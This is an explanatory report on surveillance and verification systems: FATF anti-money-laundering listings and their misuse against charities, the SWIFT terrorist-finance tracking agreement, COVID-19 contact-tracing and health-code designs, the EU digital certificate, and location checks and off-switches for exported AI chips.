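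Poor grades can put a country on the "grey list", which means it has agreed to fix its failings by set dates under closer monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June. Four of them came off the list in October, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. The "black list" holds the three worst cases, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to close North Korean bank branches and to stop their own banks from handling payments for North Korean banks. It can also demand specific changes to domestic law. In October it told Iran to remove the exceptions from its criminal offence of financing terrorism.

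FATF cannot fine anyone, so a listing hurts a country mainly through how foreign banks react. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British firms must look more closely at every customer based in a black-listed country and at every relevant transaction with someone there. The same duty covered grey-listed countries until 30 June 2026. Extra checks cost money, so a bank may decide that a whole country's customers aren't worth the expense. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

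FATF tells banks not to drop whole groups of customers. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) concluded that banks drop them mainly because they are unprofitable, though the cost of compliance is sometimes a factor. Whatever the banks' reasons, a finance minister who fears being listed by FATF has good reason to pass whatever law will satisfy the evaluators, and a government that wanted a harsher law anyway can blame FATF for it.

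### What a bank must know about its customers

Under FATF's rules, banks may not open anonymous accounts. A bank must verify each customer's identity from reliable documents, find out who really controls any customer that is a company, and learn what the account is for. It must also watch for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer, and keep the records for at least five years. Countries may not let bank secrecy laws block these rules. Some researchers now propose that sellers of AI chips identify their buyers in a similar way.

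If a bank suspects that money comes from crime or is going to terrorists, it must report the customer to the national financial intelligence unit, an office that analyses such reports and passes leads to the police. American firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Staff may not tell the customer, because a launderer who knew would move the money. This secrecy also prevents innocent customers from contesting the suspicion.

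These records cover nearly everyone with a bank account, very few of whom are criminals. FATF's answer is a "risk-based approach", in which banks check low-risk customers lightly and high-risk ones thoroughly. But the synopsis acknowledges that the rules require stricter checks where the risk is high and only permit simpler ones where it is low, with warnings to use them cautiously. A bank that wants to avoid trouble will therefore ask for more documents than it needs.

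### Recommendation 8

In October 2001 FATF added a rule on non-profit organisations, now Recommendation 8, because it feared that terrorists might pose as charities or skim money from real ones. Until 2016 the rule described the whole sector as "particularly vulnerable". Several assessments have since found that terrorists seldom abuse non-profits, according to *FATF's Recommendation 8*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Governments nevertheless imposed burdensome licensing and intrusive audits on entire sectors. The worst governments made charities report on financial crime as if they were banks, and banks closed charities' accounts. RUSI attributes some of this to excessive zeal and some to intent.

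FATF's synopsis also reports that countries have justified restrictions on non-profits as "FATF compliance", in some cases deliberately. It lists forced closures and expulsions among the measures that critics had reported.

### India

India joined FATF in 2010. Three Indian laws are at issue. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires organisations to hold a licence to receive money from abroad. The Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act is the main anti-terrorism law, which parliament amended in 2012 partly to meet FATF's standards. The Prevention of Money Laundering Act lets investigators seize property and makes bail hard to get. India passed it in 2002 to qualify for FATF membership, according to a statement by three rights groups quoted in Geo News' *FATF urged to stop India from victimising rights activists*.

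Amnesty International's *Weaponizing Counterterrorism* (2023) accuses the government of using FATF's 2010 and 2013 assessments to strengthen these laws, and of using the laws against activists, journalists, academics and students. Amnesty counted more than 20,600 organisations that had lost their foreign-funding licences in ten years, nearly 6,000 of them since the start of 2022. The Home Ministry had said that most of the groups whose licences ended in January 2022 hadn't applied for renewal, so the total overstates how many the state targeted.

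Amnesty, which reported on the dispute, was also a party to it. In September 2020 the authorities froze the bank accounts of its Indian branch, which then stopped work. The Home Ministry said that Amnesty had evaded the licensing law by bringing in money from Britain as commercial investment, and that India does not let foreign-funded bodies interfere in domestic political debate. Amnesty denied breaking the law. The ministry's second reason has nothing to do with terrorism, and the FATF does not recommend that countries keep foreign donations out of politics.

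In 2022 India's Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to investigators' powers under the money-laundering law, relying partly on India's commitments to FATF. Governments had never put FATF's standard to India's voters.

FATF's evaluators arrived in India in November 2023. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the Charity & Security Network asked them to document the crackdown, and The Wire reported that a centre of the American Bar Association had published a critical analysis of the three laws. In its September 2024 evaluation, FATF graded India only "partially compliant" on Recommendation 8 and told it to focus its measures on the non-profits actually at risk. It also placed India in "regular follow-up", the lightest form of monitoring. In June 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury, FATF approved the nomination of an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as its next vice president.

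### Türkiye

Türkiye's low grades in 2019 led its parliament to pass a new law in December 2020. The law's title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but most of its articles dealt with other matters. It expanded audits of associations and let the interior minister suspend their officers if they were being prosecuted for terrorist financing or certain other crimes. Turkish prosecutors had brought terrorism charges against many journalists, lawyers and activists, so the minister could use this power against many people who were not terrorists.

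Turkish Minute reports that FATF grey-listed Türkiye in October 2021 and removed it in June 2024. During that time the government adopted the risk-based approach that FATF recommends. FATF's *Türkiye Third Enhanced Follow-Up Report* (2023) describes how an Interior Ministry office began sorting associations into high-, medium- and low-risk groups for audit. But this protects critics only if the ministry judges the risk honestly. ICNL, which studies non-profit law, reports that many Turkish civil society groups face politically motivated audits, investigations and penalties.

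The next evaluation, in September 2026, found Türkiye compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 recommendations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. Three of the 11 grades for practical results were "substantial" and eight were "moderate". FATF gave the country three years to improve and asked for more prosecutions of money laundering and better recovery of criminal assets abroad.

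### FATF studies its own rules

FATF began its review of unintended consequences in February 2021, almost 20 years after it wrote the rule on non-profits. It found that its evaluators usually noted whether a government had applied measures according to risk, but not whether those measures were harming legitimate groups. Their reports largely left out abuses, even when credible sources had described them widely. So a government could be marked down for watching charities too little, but seldom for watching them too much.

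In November 2023 FATF rewrote Recommendation 8, its rule on non-profits. The rule covers only organisations that meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, and few of those may face a high risk (FATF 2023). Countries should keep their measures proportionate and accept self-regulation where it is good enough. They need not make non-profits check their donors as banks check customers. FATF's *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* notes that FATF's guidance also gave examples, for the first time, of what governments should not do.

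A complaints procedure followed in June 2025. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism* notes that a FATF member must trigger it together with a second member, a member of a regional sister body, the IMF or the World Bank. A charity that has lost its bank account cannot start a case, and its own government is unlikely to.

Charities can still send information to the evaluators. *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, from the Council of Europe's evaluation body MONEYVAL, warns that the evaluators will share it with the country under assessment and identify the source. The evaluators have no procedure for telling the sender whether they used it. A group that fears its government has to decide whether a small chance of influencing a grade is worth the government knowing who complained.

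There is little evidence that abuse has fallen since 2023. India's grade suggests that evaluators now pay some attention to excessive measures, and in July 2026 officials from 18 Latin American jurisdictions met in Lima to discuss applying the new rule. But countries wait years between evaluations, and the reports grade governments without counting closed charities or frozen accounts. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF says that much of the documented suppression happens after an evaluation, while governments hurry to get off the grey list. Some critics therefore want to abolish the separate rule for non-profits and assess the sector along with everything else, an option Just Security describes. That would remove the most convenient excuse for abuse, though a government could still cite the general rules on terrorist financing.

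### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

Banks in about 200 countries send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium. A message can include the names, addresses and account numbers of both parties. Soon after the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began another effort to follow terrorists' money, the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, by issuing subpoenas for copies of messages that SWIFT kept at a data centre in Virginia.

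The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, after the White House had asked it not to. The Treasury said that it searched only for people with suspected links to terrorism, that SWIFT's representatives could stop a search, and that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton audited the work. The American Civil Liberties Union and Privacy International replied that Booz Allen, a large government contractor, was not an independent auditor. Belgium's privacy commission and the EU's data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European law.

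Europe gained leverage by accident of engineering. At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States, so the Treasury needed European consent to obtain them. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a temporary agreement by 378 votes to 196. A revised version took effect that August, with the following steps:

1. The Treasury asks SWIFT for categories of messages. It must explain why it needs them, keep the request as narrow as possible and leave out payments made through the common euro payments system.
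2. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy and checks the request. SWIFT may send nothing until Europol approves.
3. SWIFT sends the messages to a separate, secure database at the Treasury.
4. Before each search, an analyst must show from existing information that there is reason to believe the person has a link to terrorism or its financing. The agreement forbids data mining and automated profiling.
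5. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the EU can examine searches as they happen and block them.
6. The Treasury deletes messages that no search has extracted within five years of receiving them.

The fourth step requires suspicion before a search, whereas a bank's software searches everyone's transactions to find suspects. Most people in the database are still innocent, because SWIFT could not pick out one suspect's messages and so sent messages in bulk. The agreement limited what analysts could look up much more tightly than what the Treasury could collect.

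### What the audits found

Europol's review of the American requests was the weak point. Europol's independent data protection inspectors visited in November 2010 and found the requests nearly identical and too abstract to judge. Treasury officials had given Europol staff some of the reasons orally, on condition that nobody took notes. The inspectors concluded that the written record made a proper check impossible, yet Europol had approved every request. Europol also had an interest in approving them, since it could ask the Treasury for searches and receive the results. A second inspection in 2012 found better paperwork but still very large transfers.

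The overseers' record looks stronger. The European Commission and the US Treasury jointly reviewed the searches and counted 31,797 in the 20 months to September 2012, or nearly 1,600 a month. The overseers queried some and blocked a few, mostly because the search terms were too broad. The Commission concluded that the safeguards worked. Critics objected that the reviewers were the two parties to the agreement, and that only a few people could see the evidence. When the Dutch legislator Sophie in 't Veld asked for one of the inspectors' reports, Europol refused. The European Ombudsman took up her complaint but could not read the report either, because the United States withheld its consent.

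In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had been reading SWIFT traffic by its own means. If that was true, the agency had bypassed all six steps. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension in a nonbinding vote. The Commission asked Washington for an explanation, accepted its assurances and announced in November that it had found no evidence of a breach. Overseers can watch only the searches that pass through the system they oversee. Inspectors in Iraq had faced the same difficulty with the relays on their cameras.

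### Who decides what counts as terrorism

FATF assesses a state's laws and their results, but it holds no customer files. Banks monitor their customers and keep the files, along with the financial intelligence unit. The government that a dissident has most reason to fear can therefore easily obtain them. FATF's members write the standards together, but each state writes its own definition of terrorism, and the 2021 synopsis lists vague and overly broad offences among its concerns. A parliament can widen what every bank in the country looks for without any change to the FATF standards.

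American and European negotiators wrote their definition of terrorism into the SWIFT agreement, so neither side could openly change it alone. The bulk records were kept in Washington, and a European's local police could obtain only what a search had extracted from them. Customers would not learn of a search under either system, but under the SWIFT agreement someone outside the Treasury could see the search and object.

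Europeans obtained those overseers because their data was going to a foreign government and their parliament could block the transfer. An Indian charity or a Turkish association had no such protection. Its records stayed in the country, and foreign inspectors came mainly to check whether its government was collecting enough data.

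## Contact tracing and health certificates in the COVID-19 pandemic

Governments spent decades bringing banks under FATF's rules, but in 2020 many of them built systems within weeks to track their populations. To slow COVID-19, health authorities had to find people who had recently been near an infected person, which is called contact tracing. By that summer at least 47 countries had introduced phone apps for it, according to Liang's *COVID-19 and Health Code* (2020). The apps had the same purpose but different designs, so comparing them offers some evidence on whether a system's design can limit how a government later uses it. The comparison is imperfect because the countries also differed in their politics and police powers.

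### How the Apple and Google system worked

Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, published a joint design in April 2020. It uses Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects a phone to headphones. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the steps:

1. Each day the phone generates a random key and stores it. It keeps 14 days' worth.
2. From that day's key, the phone computes a series of identifiers by encrypting the number of the current ten-minute interval. It broadcasts one identifier at a time and changes it about every 15 minutes. Without the key, nobody can tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
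3. Other phones nearby record the identifiers they receive.
4. If the user tests positive and agrees to share, the phone uploads the keys for the days when the user could have infected others. The server combines them with other patients' keys and publishes the list.
5. Every phone regularly downloads the new keys, recomputes the 144 identifiers that each could have produced, and compares them with its own log. If it finds a match at roughly the right time, it decrypts a short message that came with the identifier. This gives the strength of the broadcast, which helps the phone estimate the distance and decide whether to warn its owner.

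If 1,000 patients each upload 14 keys, a phone has to check about two million identifiers. The download is smaller than a typical photograph.

### What a government could learn

A healthy user's keys never leave the phone, so the government learns nothing from them. When a patient uploads keys, the server receives random numbers and the times they became valid. Other people's phones do the matching, so the authorities do not learn whom the patient met, where they met or who received a warning. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* adds that the system does not collect location data or identify patients to Google or Apple.

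Some privacy gaps remained. The specification forbids the server to retain data about who uploaded a key, but a dishonest operator could break that rule. Anyone with Bluetooth receivers around a city could record identifiers, wait for the keys to be published and then trace an infected person's phone from receiver to receiver. Because the keys change daily and the server mixes them together, an outsider could do this for only one day at a time. Police could in principle show that two people had been close to each other, but only by extracting the data from both phones.

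Health ministries wrote the apps but could not change how the keys worked, because the phone's operating system managed them. This kept a ministry from quietly adding a permanent identifier, but it also gave two American companies, Apple and Google, control over a public health tool. Apple's control had already caused problems for Singapore, whose own app worked badly on iPhones because they suspended Bluetooth scanning in the background. Repeated talks with Apple did not solve the problem.

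### Cases averted in England and Wales

England and Wales launched a contact-tracing app using the Apple and Google system on 24 September 2020. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 how many cases it had prevented by the end of 2020. Kendall, a co-author, summarises their two methods in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (2021).

The first method of estimating the NHS COVID-19 app's effect on infections was a model that started from the number of warnings the app sent each day. About 6% of people who received one later tested positive, according to Specialist Pharmacy Service's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*. The researchers then estimated how many infections these people had prevented by staying at home. The second method compared similar neighbouring areas where different shares of the population used the app.

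| Method | Cases averted | Range | Reduction in total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on warnings | 284,000 | 108,000–450,000 | 13% (5–19%) |
| Comparison of neighbouring areas | 594,000 | 317,000–914,000 | 24% (14–33%) |

The two countries recorded 1.9 million cases over the period. The model's range comes from varying its assumptions, while the comparison's range is a statistical confidence interval. The comparison's estimate of the app's effect may include the effects of other differences, since people who install a health app may also be more careful.

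An update to the app's settings on 29 October 2020 provides better evidence that the app itself made a difference. After the update, the app warned 2.9 times as many people per case, and its estimated effect on infections rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study of the app's first full year, estimated that it averted about one million cases and 9,600 deaths, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths.

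### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore launched its own app, TraceTogether, in March 2020, before Apple and Google had published their design. It also exchanged Bluetooth signals and stored an encrypted log on the user's phone, deleting entries after 25 days. Unlike Apple and Google's design, it let the government decrypt the data that users' phones exchanged. Users registered with a phone number and, from June, a national identity number. Balakrishnan (2021) explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that once the government deleted a user's registration, nobody could decrypt the data that user had exchanged with other devices.

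When a user tested positive, the app uploaded the log to the health ministry, whose tracers used it to list the people to quarantine. The Apple and Google system would not have given tracers this list, and in June 2020 the government decided not to use that system, according to a timeline from Singapore Management University. Instead, the government began handing out small Bluetooth tokens to people without a suitable phone.

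Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, had promised parliament that month that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). A government information sheet, Smart Nation's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, contained the same promise.

On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Tan answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets police obtain any data for a criminal investigation (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan told parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." By then, 78% of residents had joined the programme (Balakrishnan 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

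Neither the app nor the law had changed. The police power predated TraceTogether, and it applied to the app's logs because the government could read them.

Singapore's government admitted its error within days, and parliament passed a law in February. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that the law limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to S$20,000, and agencies had to delete the data once the pandemic was over. Some legislators wanted to let police use the data for lesser crimes such as molestation, but the government refused.

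Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, reported that police had asked for TraceTogether data only once, for a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app. In April 2022, Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, reported no further use. The police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely in case somebody challenges the outcome years later, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The government deleted the rest of the data by 1 February 2024 and dismantled the system.

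The misuse that critics feared did not happen on any significant scale, and the new law appears to have worked. But its protection depended on parliament, which could have voted for a longer list of crimes, and some members asked for one.

### China's health codes

China's system both warned people and controlled whether they could enter a shop or board a train. The payment service Alipay launched its Health Code in Hangzhou on 9 February 2020, and the messaging app WeChat soon introduced another. Liang reports that the codes reached 900 million users in more than 300 cities within months.

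Users supplied their name, identity number and symptoms. The system combined these with location data from phones and records of contacts and online purchases, then assigned each person a colour. Green allowed free movement, while yellow or red meant quarantine. The length of quarantine varied by place, with a yellow code meaning seven days in Hangzhou and 14 in Shandong province. The authorities did not publish exactly how the system chose a colour. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* cites a New York Times examination of the app's code, which found that the app also sent data to the police.

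In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. In June many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had no symptoms and had met no known patients. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a woman in the coastal city of Qingdao whose Zhengzhou code turned red before she left home. Another depositor, already in Zhengzhou, found that four relatives registered in her household had red codes too.

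After the story spread, the city's anti-corruption authorities investigated and found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them in Henan and 871 elsewhere. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names the two officials who made the decision. Feng Xianbin, who ran the "social governance" department of the city's epidemic command centre, lost his party and government posts. His deputy, Zhang Linlin, received a serious warning and a demotion. The three people who carried out the order received demerits, one of them "serious".

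The penalties were disciplinary, not criminal. The investigators did not explain how epidemic-control officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers. In July, as depositors planned another gathering, some codes turned red again. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), but depositors said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

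The Henan case came to light partly because people could easily see that their codes had turned red, and more than a thousand with the same complaint could compare their experiences. A person targeted alone would find it harder to prove that an official had changed a code on purpose. *China's COVID health apps being used for social and political control* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that a human rights advocate surnamed Wang, who had no symptoms, saw her local code turn yellow the day after she arrived in the city of Datong. People whose data went quietly to the police had even less chance of noticing the misuse.

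A 2021 document from China's cabinet, the State Council, barred the use of health code data for anything other than epidemic control and required local governments to destroy the codes or handle them "properly" after the pandemic. When China dropped its controls in December 2022, Guangdong province deleted its data, and the city of Wuxi later destroyed a billion records. Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou instead merged their codes into general government services, according to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. Shanghai's data centre said the code had never been only for the epidemic.

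### Whether local storage cost too much

Officials using the Apple and Google system could not have done what officials in Zhengzhou did, because they had no list of users and no way to send a warning to a named person. The closest they could have come was to leave a transmitter at a protest, broadcast identifiers generated from an invented key, and publish the key as a patient's. Every participating phone that had stayed nearby would then have warned its owner. The officials still would not have learned who was there, and anyone who had recorded the broadcast could have matched it to the published key.

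This protection left health authorities with less information. Singapore's tracers knew whom to call, and the government reported that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. In England and Wales, the app sent seven million warnings in its first year, but the authorities could not tell who had received them, how many of those people stayed at home, or how often a human tracer had already reached them. Kendall says the design left researchers with very little data, and Barraud (2021), in *Contact-tracing apps prove that they save lives*, calls such apps inherently difficult to evaluate. Much of the uncertainty in the published estimates comes from these gaps.

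Adoption figures from Singapore and from England and Wales do not support the usual argument that people will install a contact-tracing app only if they trust it. More than 80% of Singapore's population had the app or the token by February 2021, while active users in England and Wales peaked at 38% of those old enough to use the app. The gap does not show that people prefer central systems either, because Singapore gave out free tokens and has a smaller population.

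The missing information mattered less than it might seem. The app reduced infections without it, tracers continued to interview patients, and the authorities could still adjust the threshold for a warning, as they did in October 2020. Voluntary sharing caused a larger loss, because only about 40% to 55% of app users who reported a positive test agreed to let the app warn their contacts. A voluntary central system could have had the same problem.

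Storing contact data centrally does not guarantee that an app's effect will be easy to measure. Britain's first contact-tracing app, tested on the Isle of Wight in spring 2020, used a central server. The epidemic there eased markedly, but researchers could not separate the app's effect from that of the other tracing measures.

Engineers also dispute whether decentralised systems are always safer. Buccafurri (2022) argues that its centralised protocol is more secure than the Apple and Google design when different types of attacker and target are considered. That may be true of attacks by strangers with Bluetooth receivers, but users of a central system still have to trust whoever runs the server, and in Henan the threat came from the officials who ran the system.

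The local design's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks in a country that also had human tracers. The case for Singapore's design is stronger where a government can quickly test and support everyone on the list, and where courts and legislators can punish misuse.

### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

By 2021 governments wanted travellers to prove at the border that they had been vaccinated, had recently tested negative or had recovered. This was closer to treaty verification, because one state had to check another state's claim. The EU did this without a shared database of health records.

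The system relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Marco Marsella of the European Commission outlines how it works. Suppose Finland vaccinates a woman who then flies to Portugal. Finland's health system puts her name, date of birth and vaccination details into a QR code and signs the data with its private key. It sends the public key to an EU gateway, which passes it to the other countries. An official in Lisbon scans the code with an app that already holds Finland's public key. The app confirms that Finland issued the certificate and that nobody has changed it, then applies Portugal's entry rules.

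The app can do this offline, so Finland never learns that she went to Portugal. If the app queried a Finnish database at each check, Finland would gain a log of its citizens' travels. The gateway holds only public keys and processes no personal data, according to the EU legal text published by Latvia's migration office, PMLP.

A valid signature shows who issued a certificate but doesn't prove that the vaccination took place, so a corrupt clinic could still obtain real certificates for unvaccinated people. The barcode also shows an inspector the holder's name, date of birth and medical details instead of just a pass or fail, and only data protection law stops a dishonest inspector from keeping a copy.

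The signatures also did not limit where governments could demand the certificate. France and Italy, among others, soon required people to show such a code to enter cafés and restaurants, and Italy required one at work. Many people considered this far more intrusive than an airport check, although the technology was the same. The system kept no central register of checks, so it did not record people's restaurant visits.

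### The handover to the World Health Organization

Nearly 80 countries and territories had joined the European system by June 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to take it over as the basis of its Global Digital Health Certification Network. The WHO began distributing the public keys on 1 July 2023, according to Finland's national health record service, Kanta, and certificates issued before that date could still be checked. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, described its role narrowly in Medical Xpress' *WHO to seek global certificate system, inspired by EU's COVID pass* (2023): "We will only maintain a directory of the public keys".

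National governments still hold the health records. The European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate* describes COVID-19 certificates as the first use of the network, which the WHO intends to extend to other health documents. The WHO would not need to see anyone's records to support a new kind of certificate. But each government would decide what its residents had to prove and where, and a directory of public keys gives the WHO no way to prevent abusive demands.

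## Location checks and off-switches in AI chips

An AI chip can show roughly where it is with the same kind of digital signature that the EU put on its travel certificates. The idea appeals most to the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but struggles to enforce the limits. Smugglers buy chips through shell companies in countries where the sales are legal, then ship them to countries where they are not. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An international agreement to limit computing power would also be hard to enforce, since a signatory could move chips to a site that nobody inspects.

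### How a chip shows where it is

The maker gives each chip a private key and keeps a list of the matching public keys. To check a chip's location, a computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

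Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in mainland China or on Hainan island, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That increases the radius to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan.

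A cheater can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Relaying the question through a machine in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't help, because the message still has to reach Shenzhen and return. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because network congestion can also cause delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

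Checking a chip's location by its response time works worst near borders. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within 1.3 milliseconds to show that it is not in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a reply in a third of a millisecond.

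The timing check locates the key, not the chip. Someone who extracted the key could load it into a computer near the server and run the chip elsewhere. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The server therefore needs a list of the chips that should respond, and someone has to inspect in person when one doesn't. In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by researchers at Georgetown University, recommended combining timed checks with inspections. CSET expected this to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that its shortcomings had received too little attention in the debate. The researchers also wanted a certified third party to run the servers, because the chip companies and the regulator both have interests in the results.

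### What the check reveals, and what else the channel could carry

One exchange shows that a particular chip is switched on and connected, and gives its maximum distance from the server. It reveals nothing about the program on the chip or the people using it. Repeated exchanges reveal more, such as how many chips a company is running and when it moves them. Competitors and foreign armies would like to have this information. But a data centre serves many customers from the same racks, so a chip's location there is only the location of a building. The same checks on a laptop's chip would record its owner's travels.

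The channel could carry much more than a location check needs. Once a chip regularly identifies itself to a server, engineers could make its signed reply include the software it is running, the amount of computing it has done or a fingerprint of its workload. The server could also send the chip new firmware (the built-in software that controls it), a licence with an expiry date, or an order to shut down. A timed check can confirm a location without sending any other data, as supporters argue, including in a Washington Examiner article. But whoever signs the chip's firmware can add to what it sends, and a customer whose prompts run on the chip would see no difference.

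### How Nvidia's tracking became compulsory

In December 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, announced Fleet Intelligence, software that does part of this. Customers install it to monitor the health of their chips and to check cryptographically that nobody has altered them. It also estimates the chips' location from server operating data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

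Nvidia's monitoring software was optional for customers at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that buy its chips and rent out their computing power. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites in person.

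Within a year, a tool for maintaining data centres became a condition of doing business, without a vote in any legislature. This was a fairly mild case of function creep, because Nvidia announced the change, stopping illegal exports is a legitimate purpose, and customers can read the code. But the companies the software monitors cannot easily refuse it, because they need the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval.

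### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The US chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had assured him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

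A House committee advanced the bill in March 2026, and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that they won the last Senate approval they needed on 3 December. Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill.

The most detailed public version is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House's defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The department could accept regular on-site audits, a trustworthy company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, timed checks through a landmark server, or another method it considers reliable, so electronic tracking would not be mandatory.

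The amendment covers only data-centre chips, and only outside the United States, so it would not track Americans' computers. It does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips, a kill switch or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside a set area. But it does not forbid Commerce from imposing such features under its other export powers, which it expressly preserves. Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and could then require them. In doing so it would have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

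Leaving the hardware unchanged spares chipmakers an expensive redesign, but it encourages them to put location checks and off-switches in software, which is easier to alter after the sale.

Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep its own record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand that information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips. The users in this record would mostly be companies, and all would be abroad, with little say in American politics. Supporters answer the charge of surveillance by pointing to who would hold the data. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of an AI safety group, says companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but that describes an earlier version of the bill.

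Other changes have weakened the bill. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms. The committee's March text required companies to report chips that failed a check, but the June text only lets Commerce require such reports. Rehman, a blogger who supports a treaty to pause AI development, also objects that "periodic" audits would let a cheater clear the site before the auditors came. She wants the record of chips and users to be compulsory because treaty inspectors might need it later. That may be a sensible use, but Congress is writing the law for a different purpose.

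### Identifying the people who rent the chips

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. American regulators have therefore begun to require information about customers as well.

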